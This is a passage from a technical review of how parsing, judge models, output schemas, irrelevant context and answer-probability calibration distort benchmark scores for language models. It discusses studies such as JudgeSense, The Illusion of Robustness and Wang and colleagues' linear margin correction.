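If a model got 82 per cent of its readable replies right in every prompt format, the slope would be 0.82 whatever the unreadable replies contained. The regression shows that the loss comes from the unreadable replies, but not whether those replies were correct. Finding that out requires scoring them again with a better parser.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that its original parser failed on 19.5 per cent of replies when the prompt had no worked examples and on 76 per cent when it had five. For Llama 3.3 70B with five examples, the parser lowered F1 (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) by about 0.53 and worse answers lowered it by about 0.27, so about two thirds of the apparent decline was a scoring error.

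A parser that works on one test may fail on another. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 0.1 per cent of Llama 3 8B's replies to ARC-Challenge but on 25.2 per cent of its replies to GPQA. A small mismatch between a model's output and the parser can also distort scores as much as the worst prompt format. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) traced a 76-point gap in accuracy on security logs to a single mismatched field name.

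Qwen2.5 72B nearly always gave readable replies, and its accuracy hardly varied between wrappers. The spread of 2.4 points is about what chance would produce on 200 questions if any two wrappers differed on one question in 25.

### Two studies that blame opposite methods

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to probability ranking. But in *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found that greedy decoding was less stable than probability ranking for all eight open models they tested on 52 tasks. They advise using probability ranking where possible.

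Both teams tested Gemma 2 9B, but their standard deviations for its accuracy across formats show nearly opposite patterns. The first column of figures is for ARC-Challenge, and the second is an average over the 52 tasks.

| Scoring method | Reworded templates, no worked examples | Changes of punctuation and layout, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ranking | 0.28 | 0.015 |
| Written answers | 0.005 (judge) | 0.16 (exact match) |

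The set-ups can explain most of this. Seleznyov and colleagues put two worked examples before each question, in the same format as the question. The examples show the model that an answer comes next and what it looks like, so the probabilities at that point are likely to concern the answer. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates contain no examples, and five of the 12 ask for a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that position are a poor guide to its choice.

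The studies also scored written answers differently. Seleznyov and colleagues required the whole reply, after some tidying, to match the expected answer, so an added word could cause a correct reply to be marked wrong when a judge would have accepted it. Sclar and colleagues, who also used worked examples and a strict text match, had likewise found written answers less stable than answers chosen by probability ranking.

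Gemma models seem especially prone to a mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four chat models to reply with a single letter. The first-generation Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:" instead, and its most probable option letter at the first position differed from its written answer on 56.8 per cent of questions. Its accuracy on MMLU was 30.2 per cent by first-token probability and 50.8 per cent by written answer. For Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on only 10.2 per cent of questions and gave nearly the same accuracy and stability. Reading Gemma's third token instead of its first helped only slightly, so the position of the letter was not the only problem.

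On this account, neither scoring method is inherently more stable. A large spread appears when the scorer checks for something other than what the model is about to write. But this explanation relies on comparing different set-ups, since neither team tried both scoring methods with and without worked examples on the same templates.

Adding up the probability of the first tokens of all permitted answers can reveal when probability ranking is comparing answers the model was unlikely to give. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", which answered the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. The scorer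 rescaled the five numbers' probabilities to add up to one and returned a forecast as usual.

For three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would answer correctly. The team then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". In all nine models tested, this raised the typical combined probability of the permitted numbers from below one half to above it. For the Qwen3 models, the chance of a higher forecast for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong rose from 49 to 62 per cent.

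Formatting alone caused a similar failure in Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. Their chat templates left out a final space, so the most probable next token was often white space instead of an answer. A low total probability for the answer options is a warning sign, but the scores can still be useful. In another of the team's tests, "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but comparing their probabilities still distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

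### Judges respond to their own prompts

A judge model avoids the rigidity of a parser but may itself be sensitive to its prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning. One pair began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both asked for YES or NO. Because a judge may also contradict itself when it gets the same prompt twice, the team measured

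Δ = agreement between the two wordings − agreement on an identical prompt

A negative value means that rewording changes verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary variation.

| Judge's task | Mean Δ |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Deciding whether a statement is factual | −0.057 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | −0.045 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −0.034 |

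For factual statements, rewording thus changed about six more verdicts in 100 than repetition did. After the team accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 0.02, their threshold for practical importance. Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale, and the effect shrank to −0.074 when the team merged the ratings into "high" and "low".

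Scoring errors can distort studies of judges too. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of *JudgeSense*, from April 2026, partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of YES and NO, which made a consistent judge appear inconsistent. In the rebuilt version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Δ of −0.158 when it compared passages, which would suggest unusual sensitivity to wording. They conclude that the figure is not evidence about wording, because 33 per cent of the model's replies were unreadable under one set of instructions and 12 per cent under the other.

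These results weaken the case for judges less than they might seem to. Hua and colleagues' judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only needed to compare the model's answer with it, which is easier than any of the four tasks in *JudgeSense*. Its instructions also stayed the same across templates. If the wording made the judge too strict, all 12 accuracies would probably fall together, with little effect on the spread. On the multiple-choice tests, the judge's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the students' (a kappa of about 0.98 or higher). On NarrativeQA the kappa was only 0.67, but the students agreed about as poorly with one another.

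The choice of judge can still matter. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviations hardly changed for six of the seven tested models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.020 when the model judged its own replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of that apparent sensitivity probably came from the judge.

### What better parsing and enforced schemas remove

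A parser can recover answers that the model has already given if it ignores code fences, accepts "Option B" for "B" and recognises equivalent expressions. This requires no statistical model or estimate of bias. An enforced output schema aims to prevent formatting errors instead. At each step, the program running the model rules out every token that would break the required structure, which would have stopped Phi-4 from beginning its JSON replies with a code fence. Mehta recommends such enforcement but did not test it.

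Enforcing a schema makes replies readable but does not necessarily make more of them correct. In *The Format Tax* (2026), enforcement raised the share of replies in the requested format from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, while accuracy went from 57.3 to 55.7 per cent. Accuracy without enforcement was higher than the share of well-formed replies, so the scorer must already have accepted some badly formed ones. This left few correct answers for enforcement to recover. With no format requirement, accuracy was 61.5 per cent.

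A schema can also lower accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Across three models, the effect of asking ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. Enforcement then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcement should not hurt if the prompt asks for exactly the structure the schema permits, because it then excludes only invalid replies. In its matched comparisons, enforced replies did better than free ones, although reasoning inside a JSON object could still be worse than reasoning in ordinary text. It may be safer to let the model reason freely and enforce the structure only for the final answer.

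Models remain somewhat sensitive to prompt format even when given strict instructions about their output. Seleznyov and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 in capital letters to write nothing but the answer. The spread in accuracy across formats still averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, and it reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A few unreadable replies may have contributed to the spread.

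When human markers read Gemma 2's replies on GPQA Diamond, the template still affected whether the answer was right for 48 per cent of the questions. Parsing cannot explain this variation, and neither a better parser nor a schema can fix the errors, because the answers themselves changed.

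## Repeated sampling of single questions

A model that samples its tokens can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. To tell format noise from this run-to-run variation, a researcher has to ask each question many times in each prompt format and compare how often the model is right.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,690 questions, asking each question 20 times as it stood and 20 times with a long stretch of nonsense in front of it. The nonsense adds about 21,000 characters of irrelevant context but leaves the question's format unchanged, whereas a new separator changes only one or two characters. The size of the effects therefore doesn't carry over to format changes. The method still applies, as does the basic finding that a change without meaning can change how often a model answers a single question correctly while its average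 accuracy hardly changes.

The team made 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm", and removed any that appear in English texts. They combined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, and pseudo-words give them almost nothing relevant to repeat. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions without answer options). The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and a judge model graded the final answer in each reply.

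### Instability, worst-tail degradation and the noise floor

Let s_i0 be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without any context, and s_ij the same probability with context j. The average effect of the M = 10 contexts on the question is

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

The mean of Δ_i over all N questions is the change in benchmark accuracy. Instability (INS) ignores the signs, so gains and losses add up instead of cancelling:

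INS = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lose most. If m is N/10, rounded up, then

WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δ_i, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δ_i

Suppose, out of ten questions, one gains 30 percentage points, one loses 30 and eight stay the same. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but INS is 6 points and WTD is 30.

Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time under either condition, two sets of 20 answers will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. This chance variation inflates WTD more than INS, because WTD selects the questions with the unluckiest draws.

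Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from existing data. For each question, they drew a simulated baseline and ten simulated contexts at random from the 20 answers given without context. All these samples come from the same prompt, so any difference between them must be due to chance. The team calculated INS and WTD on the simulated data, averaged the results over 1,000 trials and subtracted the averages from the measured values. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the noise floor was 2.1 of the 6.7 points measured for INS, leaving 4.6, and 10.6 of the 36.8 measured for WTD, leaving 26.2. For gpt-5.5, about half of each measured value was noise.

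Subtracting the whole floor probably removes too much. Luck always adds to the apparent change of a question that didn't really change, but it makes a large real loss look smaller about as often as larger. The team therefore also calculated WTD by using half of the answers to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure their loss. This gave 29.0 points for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and a higher figure than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the main results are, if anything, too low.

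### Stable averages and unstable questions

The table gives the noise-corrected results, in percentage points, for two OpenAI models and the two least stable models on two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
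| MMLU-Pro | Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

On all four benchmarks, average accuracy changed by less than 1 point for gpt-5.5 and by at most 2.1 points for gpt-5.4. But on the 50 of 500 MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-5.4 degraded most, it was right about 26 points less often after the nonsense. Accuracy on most questions hardly changed, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3 per cent of the total change.

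Gains and losses nearly cancel for some models but not for others. INS is the sum of the gains and losses, and the average change is their difference, so one can work out both. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-4.1 gained and lost the same amount, a little over 2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost about 6 points on the same test and gained 2.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 11 points on GPQA Diamond and lost 2.6. An ordinary accuracy test would have detected these last two effects but understated them, and it would have missed the effect on gpt-4.1.

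A low INS can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0, but its initial accuracy was just 3.8 per cent.

To see what went wrong on particular questions, the team had another model compare right and wrong replies from gpt-5.4. On MMLU-Pro, 62 per cent of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA nearly all were false facts. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9. gpt-5.4 began its reply with the option "19" both with and without the nonsense. Without the nonsense, it reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option, but with the nonsense it added 11 and 9 and got 19. A scoring program that read only the first line would have marked both replies wrong.

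### A shared shift can look like scattered changes

A shared shift toward one option can produce gains on some questions and losses on others, and so can a question-specific residual. INS depends on whether an answer is right, not on which option the model chose, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

One of the team's results suggests that such shifts do occur. In a separate experiment, they tested an early version of OLMo 3, a family of open models, on MMLU, which has four options per question. The model averaged 25.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, but still had an INS of 5.0 and a WTD of 17.7. Because the model didn't know the answers, the nonsense had no knowledge to disrupt. It more likely changed the model's general preference among the letters A to D, a change that calibration could in principle undo.

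Letter preferences can't explain the results on SimpleQA, which has no answer letters. Mistral Large 3 had an INS of 9.6 there and a WTD of 51.6. A uniform drop in ability doesn't explain the large losses either. For gpt-5.4, the best single estimate of such a drop was 0.19 in the log-odds of a correct answer. That would lower a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly to about 45 per cent, and would lower any other starting chance by less. The scattered changes therefore probably include a real question-specific part, but its share on multiple-choice tests is unknown. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who measured margins in a fixed direction, found that irrelevant passages caused a much more regular shift.

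### The size of a change is predictable, its direction is not

A correction would be possible if something known in advance predicted which questions will change and in which direction. Zhang and colleagues tried the model's uncertainty, measured as s_i0(1 − s_i0), which is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Across the 1,690 questions, gpt-5.4's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the squared change. This is modest, but with so few answers per question, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty was nearly uncorrelated with the direction of the change, although the data could have shown a correlation of up to about 0.55.

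One would expect this pattern from questions with small margins, because a shift in either direction can flip the answer. The team also found a correlation of 0.21 when they measured changes in log-odds, and they take this as a sign that uncertain questions are more sensitive, rather than just having more room for accuracy to change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 20 samples per question can miss large changes in log-odds when the model is almost always right. If its accuracy on a question falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the log-odds fall by 2.3, but the model will usually get 20 out of 20 both times. Shifts of the same typical size on every question could therefore produce the same correlation.

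Users can thus use uncertainty to choose which answers to check, but a program can't determine from it whether to raise or lower an answer's probability. Badly written questions did not cause the changes. Three judge models flagged questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information, and the number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of the change.

The changes in one model's answers also don't predict the changes in another's. The correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02, and 0.00 on SimpleQA. Sampling noise can't explain this result, because when the team split each model's answers into two halves and measured the changes in each, the two measurements had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between models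 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Even the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of only 0.01, so a list of fragile questions made for one version of a model may be useless for the next.

### Other contexts and shorter ones

Within one model, different kinds of irrelevant context affect some of the same questions. The team replaced the pseudo-words with random real tokens, random web pages, or a series of other questions from the same benchmark, along with the model's answers. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by two kinds of context had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The benchmark questions and answers caused the highest INS, perhaps because they most resemble the task. The average correlation was 0.70 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, where the team could read the answer probabilities directly and so avoid the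 sampling noise that lowers the other two figures.

All of these changes are measured from the same clean prompt, which could by itself make them correlate. If gpt-5.4 happened to do unusually well on a question in its clean form, every context would seem to hurt its performance on that question. This effect is probably small, because it would appear with both short and long contexts, yet for gpt-5.4 the changes from 10 and 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words correlated at only 0.08.

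Even ten tokens of context, which is closer in scale to a change of format, raised both INS and WTD. For gpt-5.4, WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The shortest and longest contexts affected largely different questions, so the results for long contexts are little help in predicting which questions a new separator would flip.

### Why a repeatable effect is still hard to correct

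Because Δ_i is an average over ten contexts, effects specific to one nonsense string largely cancel out. If five contexts raised a question's accuracy by 20 points and five lowered it by 20, Δ_i would be zero. INS therefore understates how much a single context can change accuracy. Separating the effects shared across contexts from those specific to one would require a variance components analysis, which splits the variation by source, and more than two answers per context.

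The correlation of 0.73 between halves shows that the effect remaining after averaging is repeatable on each question, so one can estimate it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time on the clean prompt and 40 per cent after the nonsense. Twenty answers of each kind would reveal the 50-point loss, and a program could in theory add those points back. But the estimate requires answers to the clean prompt, and anyone who has those can use them instead of correcting the others.

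A correction would be useful only if it could predict the effect without running the clean prompt. Neither the model's uncertainty nor other models' results predict the direction of the effect. The effect of another kind of context on the same question is a partial clue, but measuring it requires running the clean prompt.

A model's answer to the clean prompt is also not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 8.5 points more accurate on GPQA Diamond with nonsense text in its prompt, so restoring its original answers would have lowered its accuracy. Format effects are harder still to correct because there is no neutral format to return to.

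### Reasoning and training

Letting a model reason before it answers made it much more stable. Low reasoning effort, about 130 tokens per question on average, raised gpt-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2 to 87.9 per cent and sharply reduced both INS and WTD. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. At high effort, calculation errors largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

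Asking gpt-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, its INS fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, its WTD fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6. Working through a calculation gives a model a chance to catch mistakes, but there is less to work through when it has to recall a fact, such as which team came second in a football group.

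Training, by contrast, tends to increase instability. In OLMo 3, instability appeared during pretraining as the model got better at the task. It then increased substantially when the developers trained the model on example replies, and again when they trained it to prefer some replies over others. Post-training also raised INS from 3.7 to 6.3 for Qwen3.5 9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 for Gemma 4 12B, whose WTD rose from 24.5 to 40.7.

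Part of this increase may come from how the team measured it. For these open models, they used the probability of the correct option instead of sampled answers. If a margin moves from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62 to 38 per cent. If training has made the model more confident by multiplying all its margins by four, the same flip takes the probability from 88 to 12 per cent. INS would triple even though no more answers had changed.

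### Accuracy that has to hold every time

Newer models remain inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, and that a model passes only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

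The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8 per cent of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4 per cent of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6 per cent.

A drop of this kind is to be expected when all 16 answers have to be right. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of being wrong, it would pass only 70 per cent of families. It passed 92.4 per cent, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. The tasks are within its ability, because the top five models all scored 100 per cent on a more lenient measure that allows retries.

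The benchmark is only indirect evidence about format noise. A variation that changes the objects in a question changes its content, and the family score doesn't separate the effect of the variations from the effect of repeated attempts. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so failures are more common than they would be on easy questions in general. Faisal reports that the human raters made mistakes too, averaging 90.8 per cent on a single attempt.

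*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that 316 of the 544 tasks include an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Thinking longer does little to help a model that has miscounted the mugs in an image, just as it does little for half-remembered facts in SimpleQA.

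## Paired measurements of answer probabilities

Measuring the margin on the same question before and after a change to the prompt can show whether the change pushes a model toward one particular answer, which counting right and wrong answers can't. Wang and colleagues did this with models that take both images and text, and their results are the strongest evidence that some prompt-format noise is regular.

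The yes-or-no questions came from four image tests: POPE (whether an object is in the picture), AMBER (objects, their attributes and relations), MME (perception and some reasoning) and part of GQA (objects and their layout). The team asked each question once alone and once followed by an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence of 13 to 30 words. They removed words such as "yes" and "no" from these sentences and discarded any that resembled the picture. In one condition, an extra line introduced the sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image".

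The models mostly shifted toward answering "no". In the "possibly related" condition, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MME fell from 87.6 to 60.1 per cent. It changed 42.0 per cent of its answers, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, so nearly every change was from "yes" to "no". One exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, where its share of "yes" answers rose by 9.1 points.

### A straight line through the margins

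Let m₀ be a question's margin ("yes" minus "no") without the added text and m_c its margin with it. Wang and colleagues fitted

m_c ≈ a · m₀ + b

which is the shared shift without the residual. The table gives their main results. R² is the share of the variation in the new margins that the line explains, and the last column is −b/a, the original margin at which the new margin is zero.

| Model | Test | a | b | R² | Original margin needed to stay at "yes" |
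|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 0.55 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.79 | 2.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | 0.54 | −1.08 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 0.48 | −0.92 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | POPE | 0.56 | −1.58 | 0.86 | 2.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.86 | 2.73 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MME | 0.56 | −1.13 | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | GQA | 0.62 | −1.55 | 0.78 | 2.50 |

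The paper attributes these figures to a neutral presentation of the sentence, but its appendix lists them under the "possibly related" line, and the appendix is probably correct.

The added text roughly halved the margins and then moved them toward "no" by one unit or more. The line fitted InternVL3-8B even better, with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96. It fitted Qwen2-VL-7B much worse, with an R² of 0.63 on AMBER, 0.51 on GQA and 0.42 on MME, where that model's answers had changed most.

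The slope and intercept also depend on how the text enters the prompt. These are results for LLaVA on POPE:

| Added text | a | b | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly related" line and sentence, after the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| "Possibly related" line alone, after the question | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |
| "Possibly related" line and sentence, before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |

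The nine-word introduction produced most of the effect, with or without the irrelevant sentence. When the same text came before the question, the shift toward "no" almost disappeared.

The direction of the drift also depends on the answer words. When the team asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the intercept became positive, and the share of "True" answers on POPE rose from 44.1 to 86.6 per cent in the "possibly related" condition. The added text therefore doesn't make the model more likely to deny things in general, and an intercept measured with one pair of answer words may have the wrong sign for another.

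### How attention could produce the line

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. At each position, the model gives every available token i a score s_i. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

Without the added text, an original token's weight is exp(s_i) / Z_O, where Z_O is the sum of exp(s_i) over all original tokens. The added tokens contribute a sum of their own, Z_C, so the denominator becomes Z_O + Z_C. This multiplies every original weight by the same factor,

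λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C)

and leaves a share of 1 − λ for the added tokens. If o₀ is the original output and o_C the average over the added tokens alone, the new output is

o_c = λ · o₀ + (1 − λ) · o_C

If the margin depends on this output in a straight line, it follows that

m_c = λ · m₀ + (1 − λ) · m_C

where m_C is the margin that the added tokens would produce by themselves. The slope a is then λ, and the intercept b is (1 − λ) · m_C. The added text shrinks the original margin because it takes some of the attention, and it adds a constant because it has a preference of its own.

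The derivation assumes that the original tokens keep their scores. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the same identity for tokens added at the start of a prompt and notes that the identity holds only within one layer. Added tokens in lower layers change the inputs from which higher layers compute their scores. The derivation also needs λ to be the same for every question, but *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) writes it as a function of the input. Any variation in λ between questions becomes part of the residual. A real model also has many layers and attention heads, each with its own λ, and the steps from their outputs to the margin need not be linear.

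Two of the paper's measurements fit the simple version poorly. In the tests with text before the question, the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 for short sentences to 0.74 for long ones, although longer text should take more attention and so lower the slope. The fitted values for POPE also imply that m_C is −1.05 / 0.45, or about −2.3. When the team removed the question and measured the model's margin on the added text alone, the average, calculated from the published intercepts, was only about −0.8 with a blank image and −1.1 with the original one. This margin isn't quite the same quantity as m_C in the derivation, but one would expect the two to be closer. Wang and colleagues describe the argument as motivation for the line, not a full causal account, so the evidence for the line is the fit itself.

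### Reversing the shift

If the line is known, one can run it backwards:

m_cal = (m_c − b) / a

The team estimated a and b for LLaVA on some of a test's questions and used them to correct the margins on the rest. They also applied the values from POPE unchanged to the other tests. All figures in the table are percentages and apply to text introduced as "possibly related".

| | POPE | AMBER | MME | GQA |
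|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without added text | 86.1 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy with added text | 78.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy after correction | 84.6 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Accuracy after correction with POPE's values | – | 80.1 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| Flips with added text | 16.6 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 36.3 |
| Flips after correction | 6.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Flips after correction with POPE's values | – | 14.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

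The correction recovered roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the lost accuracy and removed more than half of the flips. Values from POPE worked about as well as values from the test itself, so for LLaVA the shift depends largely on the model and the prompt design, and much less on the particular test. For the Qwen2-VL models, the paper reports that correction could reduce flips but did not consistently restore accuracy.

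Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the corrected answer is "yes" whenever m_c is above b. The correction therefore moves the cut-off from 0 to −1.05, much as Zhao and colleagues raised the cut-off for "Positive". The slope affects the model's confidence but has little effect on its choices. In a separate comparison on POPE, a correction that only added a constant left 5.4 per cent of answers flipped, against 5.0 per cent for the full version, although it predicted the new margins much less accurately.

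LLaVA's written answers changed far less than its margins. Under greedy decoding, the same added text flipped 2.3 per cent of its answers on POPE and lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 85.2 per cent. The correction on POPE mostly repaired a loss that appears when answers are ranked by probability, but that a person reading the replies would hardly have noticed. According to the paper, the sign of the margin matched the written answer on more than 90 per cent of questions for every model and test. On AMBER, that can't be true both with and without the added text, because the text flipped 29.2 per cent of the signs but only 5.7 per cent of the written answers.

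### Why close questions stay wrong

An R² of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, and that tenth matters most where the model is undecided. LLaVA's values for POPE are a = 0.55 and b = −1.05. If the original margins have a standard deviation of 3 (the paper's other figures for POPE imply about 3.2), the line accounts for a variance of 0.55² × 3², or 2.72. If that is 90 per cent of the total, the residual has a variance of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.55.

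The correction divides the residual by a along with everything else, so the error in the corrected margin has a standard deviation of 0.55 / 0.55 = 1. For any slope, it is

s · √((1 − R²) / R²)

where s is the standard deviation of the original margins. If the residuals follow a bell curve of the same width for every question, one can calculate how often an answer has the wrong sign, meaning a different sign from the original margin.

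| Original margin | Expected new margin | Wrong sign before correction | Wrong sign after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.33 | 1% | 31% |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | 92% | 31% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 82% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 46% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 14% | 0.1% |

The correction almost always restores the answer to a question with an original margin of 3, but a question with a margin of 0.5 still has the wrong answer nearly a third of the time. The correction also introduces errors in answers that the drift toward "no" had left unchanged. At a margin of −0.5, moving the cut-off flips the answer in 31 per cent of cases. No choice of a and b avoids these errors, because they come from the residual.

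With a poorer fit, questions with wider margins can also end up wrong. At an R² of 0.74, the lowest in the main results, the error would have a standard deviation of 1.8, and a question with a margin of 3 would end up wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

If the original margins followed a single bell curve centred on zero, this model would predict flips on 23 per cent of questions before correction and 10 per cent after it. The measured rates for POPE are lower, at 16.6 and 6.1 per cent, because the real margins cluster away from zero, averaging 2.10 where the right answer is "yes" and −2.76 where it is "no".

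In other tests too, answers to close questions are more likely to change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. In random pairs of one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 82 per cent of the time. The figure was still 76 per cent among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect which questions the model knows.

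Estimating a and b requires pairs of margins, measured with and without the added text, so the correction is useful only if those values carry over to new questions. They carried over between tests, but a new position, introduction or pair of answer words would require new paired margins. Wang and colleagues also tried calibrating without clean prompts, but accuracy depended heavily on the choice of dummy input. Subtracting the margin for the image and added text without the question gave 84.8 per cent accuracy on POPE, about as good as the paired correction. Keeping the question and blanking out the image instead gave only 75.5 per cent, lower than with no correction.

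### Regular shifts and unpredictable directions

Zhang and colleagues could not use a model's uncertainty to predict whether nonsense text would help or hurt it on a given question. Their result is compatible with a regular drift toward "no", which helps when "no" is the right answer and hurts otherwise.

They also simulated a uniform loss of ability 200 times, and none of the simulations reproduced the observed link between uncertainty and the size of the change. But they did not test a common shift toward one answer.

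The position of the text may matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues put their nonsense text before the question. When Wang and colleagues put text before the question, the intercept was −0.04 and the boundary hardly moved, so the few remaining flips must have come almost entirely from the residual, which has no common direction to predict. Both studies are consistent with the idea that text between the question and the answer can add a constant push, while text before the question mostly causes scattered changes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in the amount of added text, and Zhang and colleagues tested much newer models than LLaVA-1.5-7B on tasks with many more possible answers.

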